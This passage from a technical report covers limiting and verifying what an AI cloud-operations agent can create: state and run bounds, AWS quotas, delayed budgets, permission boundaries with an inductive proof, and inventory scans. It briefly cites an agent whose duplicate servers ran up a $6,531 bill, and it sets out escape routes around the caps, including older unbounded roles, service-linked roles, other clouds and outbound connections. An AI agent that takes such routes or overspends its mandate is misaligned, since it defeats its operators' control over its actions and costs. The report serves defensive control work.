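|A(s)| ≤ b for every state s that it can reach,

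and a *run bound* b if

|A(s₀) ∪ A(s₁) ∪ A(s₂) ∪ …| ≤ b for every possible run s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → …

A state bound limits how many objects exist at one time, while a run bound limits how many appear during a whole run. As *Verification of Data-aware Business Processes in the Presence of Ontologies* (2016) points out, a run bound implies a state bound, because the objects present at any moment are among those that appear during the run.

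A limit on how many resources can exist at once does not limit how many can be created over time. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) gives the example of a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock, each with room for one item. The warehouse never holds more than k + 1 items, but any number of items can pass through it over time.

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that verification is decidable under a run bound if every service always gives the same answer to the same request. Creation calls can give different answers to the same request. For services like these, a run bound would limit how often anyone may repeat a request, which the researchers consider too restrictive. They showed that a state bound is enough to make verification of such services decidable, provided that the property being verified follows an object only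 while the object stays in the database.

A state bound is enough because names don't matter. Suppose the agent keeps creating a function and deleting it forever, using a new name each time. The account still has only two configurations, one with a function and one without. A program can give each new function the name of a deleted one, so it has only finitely many states to examine.

In the construction by De Giacomo and colleagues, if no state contains more than b objects and no action takes more than N parameters, the program needs at most 2b + N names. If an account holds at most 20 objects and each action takes at most two parameters, 42 names are enough to represent histories of any length.

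Cloud limits fit this classification as follows.

| Limit | Example | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on resources that exist at once | At most ten functions at any time | A state bound for functions |
| Lifetime creation budget | The agent may create ten functions in total | A run bound for the agent's functions |
| Rate limit | At most ten new functions an hour | Neither bound over unlimited time, but at most 240 new functions in a day |
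| Cap where nobody can delete | At most ten functions, all permanent | Both bounds for functions |

Each of these limits covers only one type of resource, so the account's overall state is bounded only if every type of object in the model has a limit.

### Why the limit has to come from outside

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a system has a run bound, or whether it has a state bound. Engineers therefore can't always find a bound by analysing the actions, and may have to impose one.

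Some quick partial tests use a graph of how values move around the database. Roughly, a system fails the test for a state bound if one loop in the graph can generate new values indefinitely and pass them to another loop that keeps them. Passing guarantees a state bound, but a system that fails may still have one.

The test would rarely help with a cloud account, because the account keeps each resource until someone deletes it. If the agent can create functions repeatedly, the system will normally fail the test. This result is correct, since without a quota nothing stops the functions from accumulating.

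De Giacomo and colleagues describe how to impose a bound by adding a condition to every action, so that the action can run only if the result stays within the bound. In one of their examples, a phone camera takes a photo only if the memory has room for it. If the starting state is within the bound, every later state is too, by the same induction that proves an invariant. A provider enforces such a condition when it refuses to create an eleventh function under a quota of ten.

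They also prove that an algorithm can decide whether a system that starts within a particular bound will ever exceed it. The company could therefore check whether the agent's actions might ever produce more than ten functions. If they might, engineers could test eleven, twelve and so on, but this search will end only if a limit exists.

Blocking actions can leave a system stuck, so De Giacomo and colleagues recommend always having an action that removes something. This matters for the operations agents from AWS and Microsoft, which cannot delete resources. If such an agent fills a quota with test functions, a person has to delete some before it can create more. Developers in the same account usually share that quota, so leftover functions could also prevent them from creating something they need for an urgent repair.

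### Questions about deleted resources

In *First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus* (2018), Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues corrected the 2012 paper's further conclusion that verification under a state bound becomes undecidable once properties can refer to objects that no longer exist. That conclusion relied on a common assumption that the first-order μ-calculus, which describes the possible futures branching from each state, could express everything that first-order linear temporal logic can express about single histories. Calvanese and colleagues proved this assumption false.

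Under a state bound, an algorithm can answer any question in the first-order μ-calculus, including questions about deleted objects. Questions in first-order linear temporal logic remain undecidable in general. Two questions about an audit log illustrate the difference:

- For every function that ever exists, is there a possible future in which the log records its deletion?
- Is there a single history in which the log records the deletion of every function that ever exists?

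An algorithm can answer the question about possible futures, because it can consider a different future for each function. The question about a single history is harder, because one history has to work for all the functions, and there may be infinitely many functions. No algorithm can answer every question of that kind, though some may be easy.

The release rule avoids this problem because it concerns only the endpoints, builds and approvals that exist at one moment. However, approvals are permanent, and the pipeline stores every build under a new name. If the company keeps them all, their number grows as long as it releases software, so the listed pipeline has no state bound even if the agent creates nothing. The company could restore the bound by deleting old builds together with their approvals.

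*Recency-Bounded Verification of Dynamic Database-Driven Systems (Extended Version)* (2016) treats state bounds as too restrictive for systems that depend on an unlimited history. It proposes checking only behaviour in which each action uses recently added data. This can find faults, but it cannot rule out those that involve older data, such as a fault that occurs when releasing a two-year-old build.

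An invariant that every action preserves needs no limit on the number of resources, so a quota helps verification most when engineers cannot find a suitable invariant and have to search through states.

### Counting the states under a quota of ten

Suppose the company limits the agent to ten functions at a time. The model can then have ten slots, each of which is empty or holds one function. A function is either private or public, and it contains an approved build, an unapproved build or no build yet. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 configurations, so a slot has seven possible conditions including empty. The ten slots together have

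7¹⁰ = 282,475,249

states, which an ordinary computer can examine one by one.

If the functions differ only in their names, counting them by condition is enough, as it was for the preview buckets. The number of ways to divide ten slots among seven conditions is

C(16, 6) = 8,008.

This smaller number ignores links between functions. If any function may call any other, ten functions have 10 × 9 = 90 possible links and

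2⁹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷

possible patterns of links. Treating the functions as interchangeable divides this by at most 10!, or about 3.6 million, which still leaves more than 10²⁰ patterns. A company that wants to check every state may therefore gain more by preventing test functions from calling one another than by lowering the quota slightly.

A quota of 100 would give 7¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁸⁴ states for separately named functions, and about 1.7 billion for interchangeable functions without links. De Giacomo and colleagues show that verification time can grow exponentially with the bound, and that no algorithm avoids this in the worst case.

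### One public function is enough to break the release rule

With a quota of one, the model has a single slot and seven states, so a program can determine whether the agent can break the release rule. The agent can break it, because in one of those states the function is public and contains an unapproved build.

A larger quota adds more ways to break it. With ten slots, the functions comply with the rule only if none of them is both public and running an unapproved build. Each slot then has six acceptable conditions, which gives

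6¹⁰ = 60,466,176

acceptable states, about 21% of the total. This percentage counts states and is not a probability, since an agent might never enter most of them.

A quota above zero limits the extent of a breach but cannot prevent one. How much that helps depends on the kind of harm. If the main danger is cost or network traffic, a limit of ten servers may keep the harm tolerable. If the danger is that unreviewed code will reveal customer data, one public function could reveal all of it, and a quota that blocked nine more would make little difference.

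A quota of zero bans a type of resource, so the agent cannot create an unlisted resource of that type. A quota equal to the number of listed resources can have a similar effect. If the account may have only one public endpoint, the listed endpoint uses up the quota, and the provider refuses the agent's request for another.

However, a quota limits only how many endpoints exist, so anyone who can delete the listed endpoint can create a different one in its place, and the count will still be one. The company would also have to protect the listed endpoint from deletion. The limits, like an invariant for the release rule, would have to cover every type of resource that can have a public address.

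### How quotas work on AWS

AWS quotas help keep resources available and prevent customers from accidentally creating more than they need, according to AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas*. AWS did not design them for use in proofs. Each AWS service defines its own quotas and default values. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Service Limits Explorer* lists 14,215 quotas, including 51 for API Gateway, 21 of which are adjustable.

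Some quotas limit how many things exist or run at once, and others limit activity over time. In AWS's service for AI-assisted operations, for example, the quota on concurrent investigations is a state bound, and the quota on monthly investigations is a rate limit because the allowance renews each month. A lifetime limit on how many resources an agent creates would probably have to come from the company's own software, such as a program that makes the agent's creation calls and keeps a permanent count.

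#### Accounts and regions

According to AWS's *What is Service Quotas?*, most quotas apply separately in each region, such as the limit on private networks, but some cover the whole account, such as the limit on roles. The limit on roles matters for the safety question about identities because it caps how many roles can exist in the account, including those an agent creates.

A regional quota can be much looser than it looks. In an example in AWS's *How can I request, view, and manage service quota increase requests*, an account may have five Elastic IP addresses, which are fixed public internet addresses, in one region. If the same quota applied in all 39 AWS regions, and the customer had enabled them all, the account could have

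5 × 39 = 195

addresses. A state bound for the whole account has to add up the quotas of every region that the agent can use. Each new account also has its own default quotas, so an agent that could create accounts could escape any total calculated for the existing ones.

#### Raising and lowering a quota

Customers can request a quota increase through the web console, an API call or a command, and AWS Support may approve the request, deny it or approve part of it. An agent with the right permission could therefore request an increase itself. If a quota is adjustable, the company's proof also depends on nobody raising the limit while the company relies on the proof. Removing the agent's permission to request increases would help, but a developer could still request one without realising that a proof depends on the old value.

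AWS's *Request a Quota Increase with Service Quotas* specifies that the new value must be greater than the current one, so a customer cannot use that procedure to lower a quota from 100 to ten, or to zero. A company that wants a tighter limit needs another way to refuse calls that create the resource, such as a permission policy that bans the resource type altogether.

#### Resources without a cap on their number

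Some resources have no useful limit on their number. AWS's storage service, S3, has a quota for buckets but no maximum number of objects in a bucket, so AWS will not stop builds from accumulating there. For Lambda, AWS limits the total size of stored code rather than the number of functions, so an account could hold very many functions if they are small. The company would have to impose the ten-function limit in the example.

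Quotas normally apply to an account, not to a particular agent or task. A separate account for each agent's work, which InfoQ recommends for agents with cloud credentials, would give each agent its own quotas. The agent's test resources would then not use up the release pipeline's quotas, and engineers could calculate a bound for the agent's account alone.

### Budgets and delayed billing data

A spending limit may not cap how many resources can ever be created. If every new resource costs at least c dollars and the company enforces a total budget of B dollars, nobody can create more than B / c resources. But an unused function may cost nothing, so c can be zero, and then the budget sets no limit on the number of resources. Budgets also usually start again each month, so they don't limit the lifetime total.

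The bigger practical problem with AWS Budgets, which tracks spending against a limit, is delay. A quota can block a creation call when the agent makes it, but Budgets relies on billing data that arrives later. According to InfoQ, the data in AWS's Cost Explorer can be up to 24 hours old. Kelly quotes AWS documentation that Budgets updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update.

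AWS Budgets can also act on the account when spending passes a threshold, for example by applying a policy that denies permission to create more resources. But by then that money has already been spent, and existing servers keep running under the policy. AWS also warns that costs may continue to rise after it sends a notification.

The bill from the DN42 scan gives an idea of how much this delay could cost. If the operator's figure of $6,531.30 is right and the agent spent it evenly over 24 hours, the rate was

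$6,531.30 / 24 ≈ $272 an hour.

The agent would have used up a $100 budget in about 22 minutes. Suppose AWS Budgets had updated just then and missed the final charge. If the next update came 8 to 12 hours later and included every charge up to then, the agent would have spent roughly another $2,200 to $3,300 before the budget action began. If the data had been a full day old, the operator would have stopped the agent before the action took effect.

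The real spending rate was probably uneven, since the agent appears to have added duplicate servers as it went. Slower spending at the start would have made the budget last longer, but each hour of delay after it ran out would have cost more.

Creation events are available much sooner. InfoQ reports that AWS's audit log records a call to start a server within minutes. At the average rate above, the bill would have been about $45 if an alert had arrived after ten minutes, though someone would still have had to read the alert and stop the agent.

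A quota could have stopped the duplicates without waiting for anyone. AWS measures its main quotas for rented servers in virtual processors. The five servers that the agent planned have

5 × 48 = 240

processors. If the quota had been exactly 240 in one region and zero elsewhere, AWS would have let those five run and refused every further server of that kind. By the earlier estimate, those five would have cost about $419 for the day.

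However, the quota would not have covered the load balancers, functions or network traffic. If the account's quota was already above 240, the operator also could not have lowered it through AWS's ordinary request procedure.

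## Permission boundaries: limits on what new resources and identities may do

A permission limit can block the call that makes a function public, no matter how many functions exist, whereas a quota of ten functions still lets the agent publish one unreviewed build. An administrator can also write the limit so that it applies to roles the agent has not created yet. Whether the limit works depends on how the provider combines the policies that apply to a call.

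### How AWS decides a request

An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under stated conditions. Several kinds of policy can apply to one call:

- An *identity policy* grants permissions to a user or role.
- A *permission boundary* caps what one user or role can do, and grants nothing.
- An *organisation policy* caps whole accounts. AWS has one type for identities, the service control policy (SCP), and one for resources, the resource control policy.
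- A *session policy* narrows one set of temporary credentials.
- A *resource policy* belongs to a resource, such as a bucket, and lists who may use it.

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. AWS (2025) gives the order of its checks:

1. AWS searches all the applicable policies for a statement that denies the request. If it finds one, it refuses.
2. It refuses unless the organisation policies allow the request.
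3. It reads the resource policy, which in some cases can grant the request immediately.
4. It refuses unless an identity policy or the resource policy allows the request.
5. If the role has a permission boundary, AWS refuses unless the boundary allows the request.
6. If the credentials came with a session policy, AWS refuses unless that policy allows the request too.

Leaving resource policies aside, the result is an intersection, as AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains. Write I, B, O and S for the sets of requests that the identity policies, the boundary, the organisation policies and the session policy allow, and D for the requests that any policy denies. The requests that succeed are

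E = (I ∩ B ∩ O ∩ S) \ D.

If a role has no boundary or no session policy, the corresponding set contains every request.

Suppose an administrator gives the agent's role a boundary that allows work on buckets, functions and databases, denies writing to the artifact bucket, and leaves out public web addresses.

| Call by the agent | Identity policy | Boundary | Organisation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
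| Create a private test function | Allows | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Create a public web address | Allows | No mention | Allows | Refused |
| Write to the artifact bucket | Allows | Denies | Allows | Refused |
| Delete a database | No mention | Allows | Allows | Refused |

### Grants that bypass the boundary

In AWS, an explicit denial is a policy statement that denies a request, and an implicit denial is the absence of any statement that allows it. Both lead to a refusal in the table, but some resource policies can bypass an implicit denial, while an explicit denial always overrides any statement that allows the request.

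If a bucket's policy grants access to the agent's role by name, the boundary still applies. If the policy names one session of that role (one period of use under temporary credentials), AWS grants the request even when the identity policies, the boundary and the session policy don't mention the requested action. Within a single account, the same is true of a grant that names a user and of a grant to everyone that a condition narrows to one role.

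Write R₁ for the requests that resource policies grant to the role by name, and R₂ for those they grant in a way that bypasses the boundary. Within one account, the full formula for a role is roughly

E = (O ∩ (((I ∪ R₁) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R₂)) \ D.

AWS gives the example of a user called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. AWS refuses him access to the bucket even if the bucket's policy allows it, but he can read a secret if that secret's policy allows him to.

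The company should therefore put explicit denials in the boundary for anything the release rule depends on. The boundary in the table already has one for the artifact bucket. It also needs one for public web addresses, which it currently only leaves out.

### A cap that every new role carries

According to AWS, before it introduced permission boundaries, a central team often had to create every role that developers needed for their applications. With boundaries, the team can let developers create roles themselves, within a fixed limit on those roles' permissions. An agent that creates Lambda functions also needs roles, since every function requires an execution role.

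In AWS's example, an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Zhang's own boundary allows this only if each new user has a boundary that María wrote. When Zhang forgets to set it, AWS refuses the call. Other statements in Zhang's boundary stop him from editing either boundary policy or removing a boundary from anyone.

The users Zhang creates can't create further users, so delegation stops after one generation. The company's agent may want helpers that create helpers of their own. In that case the agent's role and all later roles can carry the same boundary, B, which contains four rules:

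1. A role may create another role only if the new role carries B.
2. A role may change another role's permissions only if that role carries B, and B is the only boundary it may set.
3. A role may not remove a boundary from any role.
4. A role may not edit, replace or delete B.

A role is a descendant of the agent if the agent's role or another descendant created it. We prove by induction on the number of calls that the agent's role and all its descendants always have the permission boundary B with its original contents.

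- *Start.* Before the first call there are no descendants, and an administrator has attached B to the agent's role.
- *Step.* Suppose the claim is true after n calls, and one of these roles makes another. If the call creates a role, rule 1 ensures that the new role carries B. If the call sets or removes a boundary, rules 2 and 3 leave B in place. Rule 4 protects the contents of B. No other call affects boundaries, so the claim is true after n + 1 calls.

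Since effective permissions lie inside the boundary, a descendant can do only what B allows, apart from the resource-policy grants described above. An explicit denial in B overrides even those grants. The proof covers any number of roles in any number of generations.

A descendant can still be more powerful than its parent. Sandhu's analysis allowed identities to create more of their own type only if a child gained nothing its parent lacked. Under AWS's looser pattern, Zhang, who can't use S3, can create a user who can. The administrator therefore has to judge everything B allows, not just what the agent's role can do today.

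The proof rests on four premises:

- the agent has no way to use permissions outside B, for example through a role without the boundary;
- services that act for the agent stay under the cap;
- nobody else changes B or removes it from a role;
- the agent creates things only in accounts that the organisation governs.

### Finding the ways around a cap

The inductive argument covers roles that the agent creates, but the account also contains older roles without the boundary. If the agent can act through one of them, the boundary on its own role does not limit what it does with the older role's permissions.

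In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) present a tool that searches AWS accounts for such gaps. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations for ways permissions can pass from one identity to another, and grouped these into 219 templates in five categories.

| Category | How an identity gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks the access control system for more | 15 |
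| Permission delegation | Something else makes the request on its behalf | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | It joins a group or takes on a role that has them | 6 |
| Code execution | Its code runs with another identity's permissions | 42 |
| Credential takeover | It obtains another identity's credentials | 7 |

Delegation and code execution account for 191 of the 219 templates, or 87%. A boundary that controlled only direct requests for permissions would therefore not cover most of them.

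TAC represents an account as a graph of identities. An arrow from one identity to another means that the first one's permissions can pass to the second. Each arrow is either on or off. TAC passes permissions along the arrows that are on until nothing changes, then turns on any other arrows that the suspect identity's permissions now allow, and repeats the process. If the permission in question reaches that identity, TAC reports the route.

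The researchers compared TAC with three existing tools on 533 configurations, each known to contain a gap. They generated 500 with a language model and checked them by hand, took 31 from a public collection, and obtained two from real companies through a security startup. The table gives the share of gaps that each tool missed.

| Test set | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
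| 500 generated | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 public | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The real configurations are the strongest evidence because each contained a route of at least five steps, but there were only two of them. The generated configurations are weaker evidence because they drew on much of the same AWS documentation and earlier research as the templates. If those sources omit a kind of gap, both the tool and the test would probably omit it too.

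A second version of TAC works when a customer won't disclose the whole configuration. It uses queries about individual permissions instead. With up to 100 queries per configuration, it missed 27% of the gaps in the generated set.

The company could run the full version with the agent's role as the suspect and "create a public web address" as the permission in question. Any route it found would show that B needs another rule. Finding none would be good evidence for the premise, but only for operations that the templates cover. Hu and Khurshid acknowledge that new AWS services may bring new kinds of route, which someone then has to add by hand.

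### Services that act for the agent

Many cloud services make calls on a customer's behalf, usually under a role that the customer gives them. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes how to keep such a service within a permissions boundary. Developers may create functions, buckets and web APIs only through CloudFormation, which works under its own role. The boundary keeps developers from using CloudFormation to create roles with more permissions than they have.

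The company can do the same for its agent by letting it hand over only roles that carry B. A test function's execution role would then also carry B, so code running in the function would have the same cap as the agent.

Some services instead use a *service-linked role*, which AWS defines for that service alone. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* says that an organisation can't restrict these roles with an SCP. For example, an auto scaling group adds servers when traffic rises and starts them under a service-linked role. The cap applies to the agent's call to create the group, but not to the later calls that start servers. B therefore has to control the call that triggers such a service, including the settings the service will use.

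People who visit a web address don't act under a role in the account, so a boundary can't stop them either. B can protect the release rule only by preventing the agent from opening the address to the public.

### Protecting the boundary from other people

The four rules bind only the roles that carry B. A developer with wider permissions could remove the boundary from a test role to get something working, and the induction would no longer apply to that role. An organisation policy can prevent this by denying everyone except one administrator role the right to edit B or remove it from a role. The company then has to trust that administrator role.

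AWS's example also shows how easily a closed list can end up in the rules themselves. María lets Zhang reset passwords and create access keys for every user except herself. If the company later appoints a second administrator and nobody updates that exception, Zhang can obtain the new administrator's credentials. Letting Zhang manage credentials only for users whose names begin with a reserved prefix would be safer, because that rule would exclude new administrators by default.

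An administrator can also remove an organisation's SCP restrictions by accident. If someone switches off SCPs, AWS detaches them all. Switching them on again leaves the organisation with only the default policy, which allows everything, until someone reattaches the others.

### Accounts that the organisation does not govern

A service control policy (SCP) applies to every user and role in an organisation's member accounts, including the root user, which otherwise has full access to its account. It does not apply to the management account, from which the organisation administers the others, so the company should never run an agent there. It also does not apply to identities from outside the organisation, so if a bucket's policy admits users from an outside account, the organisation's SCPs do not limit them.

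An account could also escape these limits by leaving the organisation. AWS's *SCP evaluation* includes a policy that forbids member accounts from leaving. In a new service that sets up projects for customers, AWS attaches a similar policy, called "BlockOrgEscape", that nobody in the project can change. The policy also prevents members from closing the account.

No AWS policy can govern an account with another provider. If the agent can pay for a server elsewhere, or finds a key to another cloud in the company's files, it can publish the code there and AWS will have no request to refuse. The company can reduce this risk by keeping payment details and other credentials away from the agent and by restricting its outgoing network connections. The induction does not cover such an account, so the company has to state openly the premise that the agent cannot use one, and defend it by other means.

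### Rules that already cover future resources

A permission boundary is useful only if the engineers know what it allows. They can't find out by trying every request, because a policy can contain wildcards that match an unlimited number of names. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates a policy into a logical formula and gives it to a solver.

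The formula has variables for the identity p, the action a and the resource r. It is true if at least one statement allows the request and none denies it. To compare policies X and Y, Zelkova checks whether

∀p ∀a ∀r (X(p, a, r) → Y(p, a, r)).

If this holds, Y allows everything X allows. An engineer can therefore write a desired upper limit as a policy and check whether the real policy stays within it.

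In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read anything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows everything X does. Y also lets strangers read the answers, which X does not.

The variable r ranges over all possible names, not just those of existing files. An analysis done today can therefore detect that if a lecturer uploads a class list to the folder next year, policy Y will make it public as soon as it is uploaded. Similarly, if the company proves that B never allows anyone to create a public web address, the result covers future addresses too, as long as B stays the same and the proof accounts for every operation that can create one.

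Wildcards make checking policies PSPACE-complete, but real policies are much easier to check than the worst case. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or encounters something it can't handle.

#### What counts as public

The talk *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* describes Zelkova as the basis of S3 Block Public Access, the account-wide setting that prevents buckets from becoming public. Blocking public access requires a precise definition of "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that AWS extracts from a policy the small set of accounts, networks and users that the policy appears to trust. If the policy grants access to anyone else, AWS treats it as public.

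A single statement in a policy can mislead when read alone. AWS gives an example of a policy in which one statement admits everybody and another denies everyone outside a particular organisation. Together they admit only members of that organisation, so the policy isn't public.

Since November 2025, customers have been able to enforce S3 Block Public Access across an entire organisation. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) notes that new member accounts automatically inherit a policy attached at the organisation level. AWS says member accounts can't then change the setting themselves. The policy therefore covers future buckets in future accounts, but not endpoints that run on functions.

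#### Several policies at once

Zelkova was built to analyze single policies, and its results for several policies can't always simply be combined. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in one account that tries to read a bucket of photos in another. The bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole but doesn't name Ace, so an analysis of that policy alone finds no access for Ace. But AWS allows the request, because Ace's administrator has passed the access on to Ace through an identity policy.

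Researchers modeled AWS's whole process for deciding whether to allow a request. Their model gave the same answers as AWS's real software on all of the approximately 1,500 combinations of policies and requests they tested. A third program, which followed AWS's documentation, gave different answers in two unusual cases. One involved permission boundaries, and AWS has since added a warning to its documentation.

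An engineer working only from the earlier documentation could therefore have proved something slightly false about a boundary. The tests covered how policies combine and relied on Zelkova's existing model for the details of each policy, so they are strong evidence but not proof that the model matches the software. Amazon already uses the model to check SCPs for unwanted access before applying them.

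Such an analysis covers one request under a fixed set of policies, but the agent can also create roles and change their policies. The company needs Zelkova or a similar tool to show what B allows, and the induction to show that B continues to apply as the agent makes these changes.

### When the provider launches a new service

An organisation policy can list what it allows or what it denies. By default, AWS attaches a policy that allows everything, and an administrator adds denials. Accounts can then use a new AWS service as soon as it launches, if an identity policy allows it. If the administrator replaces the default with a list of permitted services, accounts can't use a new service until someone adds it to the list.

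Omissions are also easier to notice in an allow-list than in a deny-list. If an allow-list lacks something that people need, a call fails and somebody complains. No call fails when a deny-list omits a new way to publish code, so the company may learn of that method only after an agent has used it.

Organisation policies apply at several levels, from the whole organisation down to a single account. A request needs permission from at least one policy at every level, so, before denials,

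O = (union of what the policies at level 1 allow) ∩ (the same union at level 2) ∩ …

In one of AWS's examples, two policies at the top level allow two services each, and the policies at every lower level allow all services, so the accounts can use exactly those four services. But a level allows any service that at least one of its policies allows, so one broad policy cancels the effect of a narrow one at the same level. AWS therefore warns against relying only on allow-lists.

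A list of allowed services is also too coarse for the release rule, because a list that included Lambda would have allowed public function URLs as soon as AWS introduced them. A list of individual operations would have kept them out, but it would be long, and AWS limits policy size. A reasonable compromise is to allow a short list of services across the organisation, allow only named operations in the agent's boundary, and explicitly deny every known way to create a public address.

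A correct denial can stop working even if its text doesn't change. AWS used to require separate permissions to use its managed MCP servers, which connect language models to AWS through the Model Context Protocol, and some customers blocked the servers by denying those permissions. AWS has since removed that separate check and warns that these denials no longer have any effect.

Microsoft and Google offer comparable controls that focus on the resource rather than the caller. Azure Policy checks a resource's properties when anyone creates or changes it. One built-in rule permits only listed resource types, although in its standard form it covers only types that support tags and a location. Google's Organization Policy sets constraints on an organisation, a folder or a project. One constraint allows or denies whole services, and another can limit Cloud Run, a service for running web applications,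 to internal traffic. Neither system normally deletes existing resources that break a new rule.

### Controls made for agents

AWS's managed MCP servers label the calls that pass through them, and policies can refer to these labels. One label marks any call from a managed server, and another names the server. AWS's security blog gives examples of policies that deny all such calls, or that let an agent read storage buckets but not delete them. A company can therefore give a developer's assistant fewer rights than the developer, even when both use the same role.

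The labels are a weak basis for a proof, because a rule that denies labelled calls doesn't stop unlabelled ones. AWS adds the labels automatically only on servers that it manages, and an assistant can bypass those servers. One of AWS's examples avoids this problem for its Kubernetes service, which runs groups of containers, by denying every operation that doesn't come through one particular server. Unlabelled calls then fail too, but developers who share the role also have to use that server.

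Giving the agent a separate role with its own boundary is more reliable, because the boundary applies however the call arrives. The agent identities AWS announced in December should make such roles easier to manage.

AWS also introduced a policy feature, in preview, in December 2025 for Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Customers write rules in the Cedar language, and a gateway checks each tool call against them before passing it on. As in AWS's main permission system, the gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permits it.

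Cedar rules can depend on the details of a tool call, so they can help enforce the release rule. The company could give the agent a tool that creates endpoints and permit its use only for approved builds. This would implement the repaired createEndpoint action from the deployment model, provided that the record of approval comes from a system the agent can't alter. However, the gateway checks only calls that pass through it, so an agent that also has ordinary cloud credentials can create an endpoint without the tool.

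*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) goes further with Omega, a research system that isolates each agent and intercepts its communication with tools and other agents. Omega interprets its policies outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't switch them off, but someone still has to write policies that cover creating resources. A function that an approved tool call creates elsewhere in the cloud would run outside Omega and would need its own permission limit.

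### When the cap blocks useful work

A boundary that secures the release rule also blocks the agent's planned test, because the business partner's systems need an address to send a request to. Developers will face the same obstacle whenever a test involves an outside service. If every such test requires an administrator, people may start asking for exceptions, and each exception weakens the premises of the proof.

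A common approach is to give the agent a separate account with no public network and no production data. The agent can have broad permissions there to create functions, buckets, pipelines and roles, while an organisation policy denies every known way to open a public address. The release rule holds whatever code the functions contain, because the account has no public endpoints.

The separation also protects the release pipeline because, as the Ace example shows, access from one account to another needs a grant on both sides. Nothing in the test account can write to the artifact bucket unless the bucket's own policy allows it, however many roles the agent creates. The company should still check for policies that grant access to the whole organisation, because these would include the test account.

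The UK government runs trial accounts in a similar way. CDDO's *Service Control Policies* (2026) describes NDX:Try AWS, which lends out accounts from a pool and restricts them with 19 service control policies (SCPs). Restrictions limit cost in accounts that are in use, and nobody can change anything in accounts that are waiting for a user or in quarantine. A company could treat its agent's accounts the same way and clean each one between tasks.

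The partner's test is still a problem, because the partner's systems can't reach an account that has no public network. A developer could save one of the rejected requests, remove any customer data and let the agent replay it. This would be enough if the fault is in how the application reads the request, but not if it depends on the connection between the two companies.

For that case, an administrator could open an address that accepts traffic only from the partner's network. Such an address might not count as public under AWS's definition for storage buckets, which the company could adopt in its deployment model. The release rule would then still hold, but unreviewed code would be handling a partner's real requests, so a person should decide whether to allow it and for how long.

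The account also needs limits on outgoing traffic, because a function with no public address can still open a connection to an outside server, which can then pass requests from the public back to it. To keep the public from reaching unreviewed code, the company has to deny public addresses and also either block outgoing connections or allow them only to destinations it has approved.

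## Inventory reconciliation: finding and handling resources the model does not list

Permission limits block only the calls that someone thought to restrict. An administrator may overlook a way to publish code, or a developer with wider rights may create an endpoint that the agent could not. Inventory reconciliation handles resources created despite these limits. Engineers compare what exists in the account with what they declared, then remove, review or adopt any undeclared resources.

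`terraform plan` can't make this comparison, because it checks only the resources in Terraform's records. The company needs a list of everything in the account, and AWS doesn't keep a complete one. Engineers can build one from periodic scans, which query the provider for the resources that exist at that moment, or from an audit log, which records the calls that create, change and delete resources.

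### Scans and the resource types they miss

A scan has to go through the account piece by piece. Even AWS Config, AWS's own service for recording how resources are configured, calls a "list" or "describe" operation for each resource, according to AWS's *how does config work*. A program that does the same has to repeat its calls for every resource type in every region. Suppose the company wants to check 300 types in all 39 AWS regions every hour. That takes at least

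300 × 39 = 11,700

calls, or more than three a second around the clock, before the program asks for any details. Yang and colleagues warn that constant scanning can exceed the provider's limits on API calls and that it delays detection. The company can lighten the load by using an organisation policy to close the regions it doesn't need.

The nearest thing AWS has to a central list is Resource Explorer, a search service. AWS's *Resource types you can search for with Resource Explorer* shows how far it falls short:

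- It covers only the types on AWS's list. The list has no entry for Lightsail, a simple service for renting small servers, and AWS removed running container tasks from it in July 2024.
- It can't find resources if the customer has encrypted access to them.
- Until someone gives the service a role of its own, it may miss older resources that have no tags.
- It lists Lambda functions but not their public web addresses.

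The missing web addresses matter most to the company. A search would find the agent's test function but not show that the public can reach it, so a program would have to check each function's address settings separately.

AWS Config has gaps too, though AWS keeps filling them. AWS (2026) added 60 resource types on 2 September, including Lightsail's servers, containers and load balancers. In May, the only Lightsail types on AWS's list for Config were disks, certificates, buckets and fixed internet addresses. The audit log had covered Lightsail since December 2016, so for almost ten years an agent could have rented a Lightsail server that appeared in the log but not in Config's inventory. In certain regions, Config also supports only some of its resource types.

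The company can use its permission boundary to deny the agent every resource type that the inventory doesn't cover.

### Audit logs and the events they leave out

AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, distinguishes two kinds of event. *Management events* are operations that create, change or delete resources, while *data events* are operations on or inside a resource, such as writing a file to a bucket. CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default, and logging them costs extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

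In the earlier example of the agent's second pipeline, the default log would show the agent creating the pipeline, but not the pipeline writing a build to the artifact bucket. To confirm that only the listed pipeline writes there, the company has to pay for data events on that bucket.

A log also covers only the period since someone switched it on. It can't reveal an endpoint that a developer created before then, so the company needs at least one scan to start from.

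### How late the information arrives

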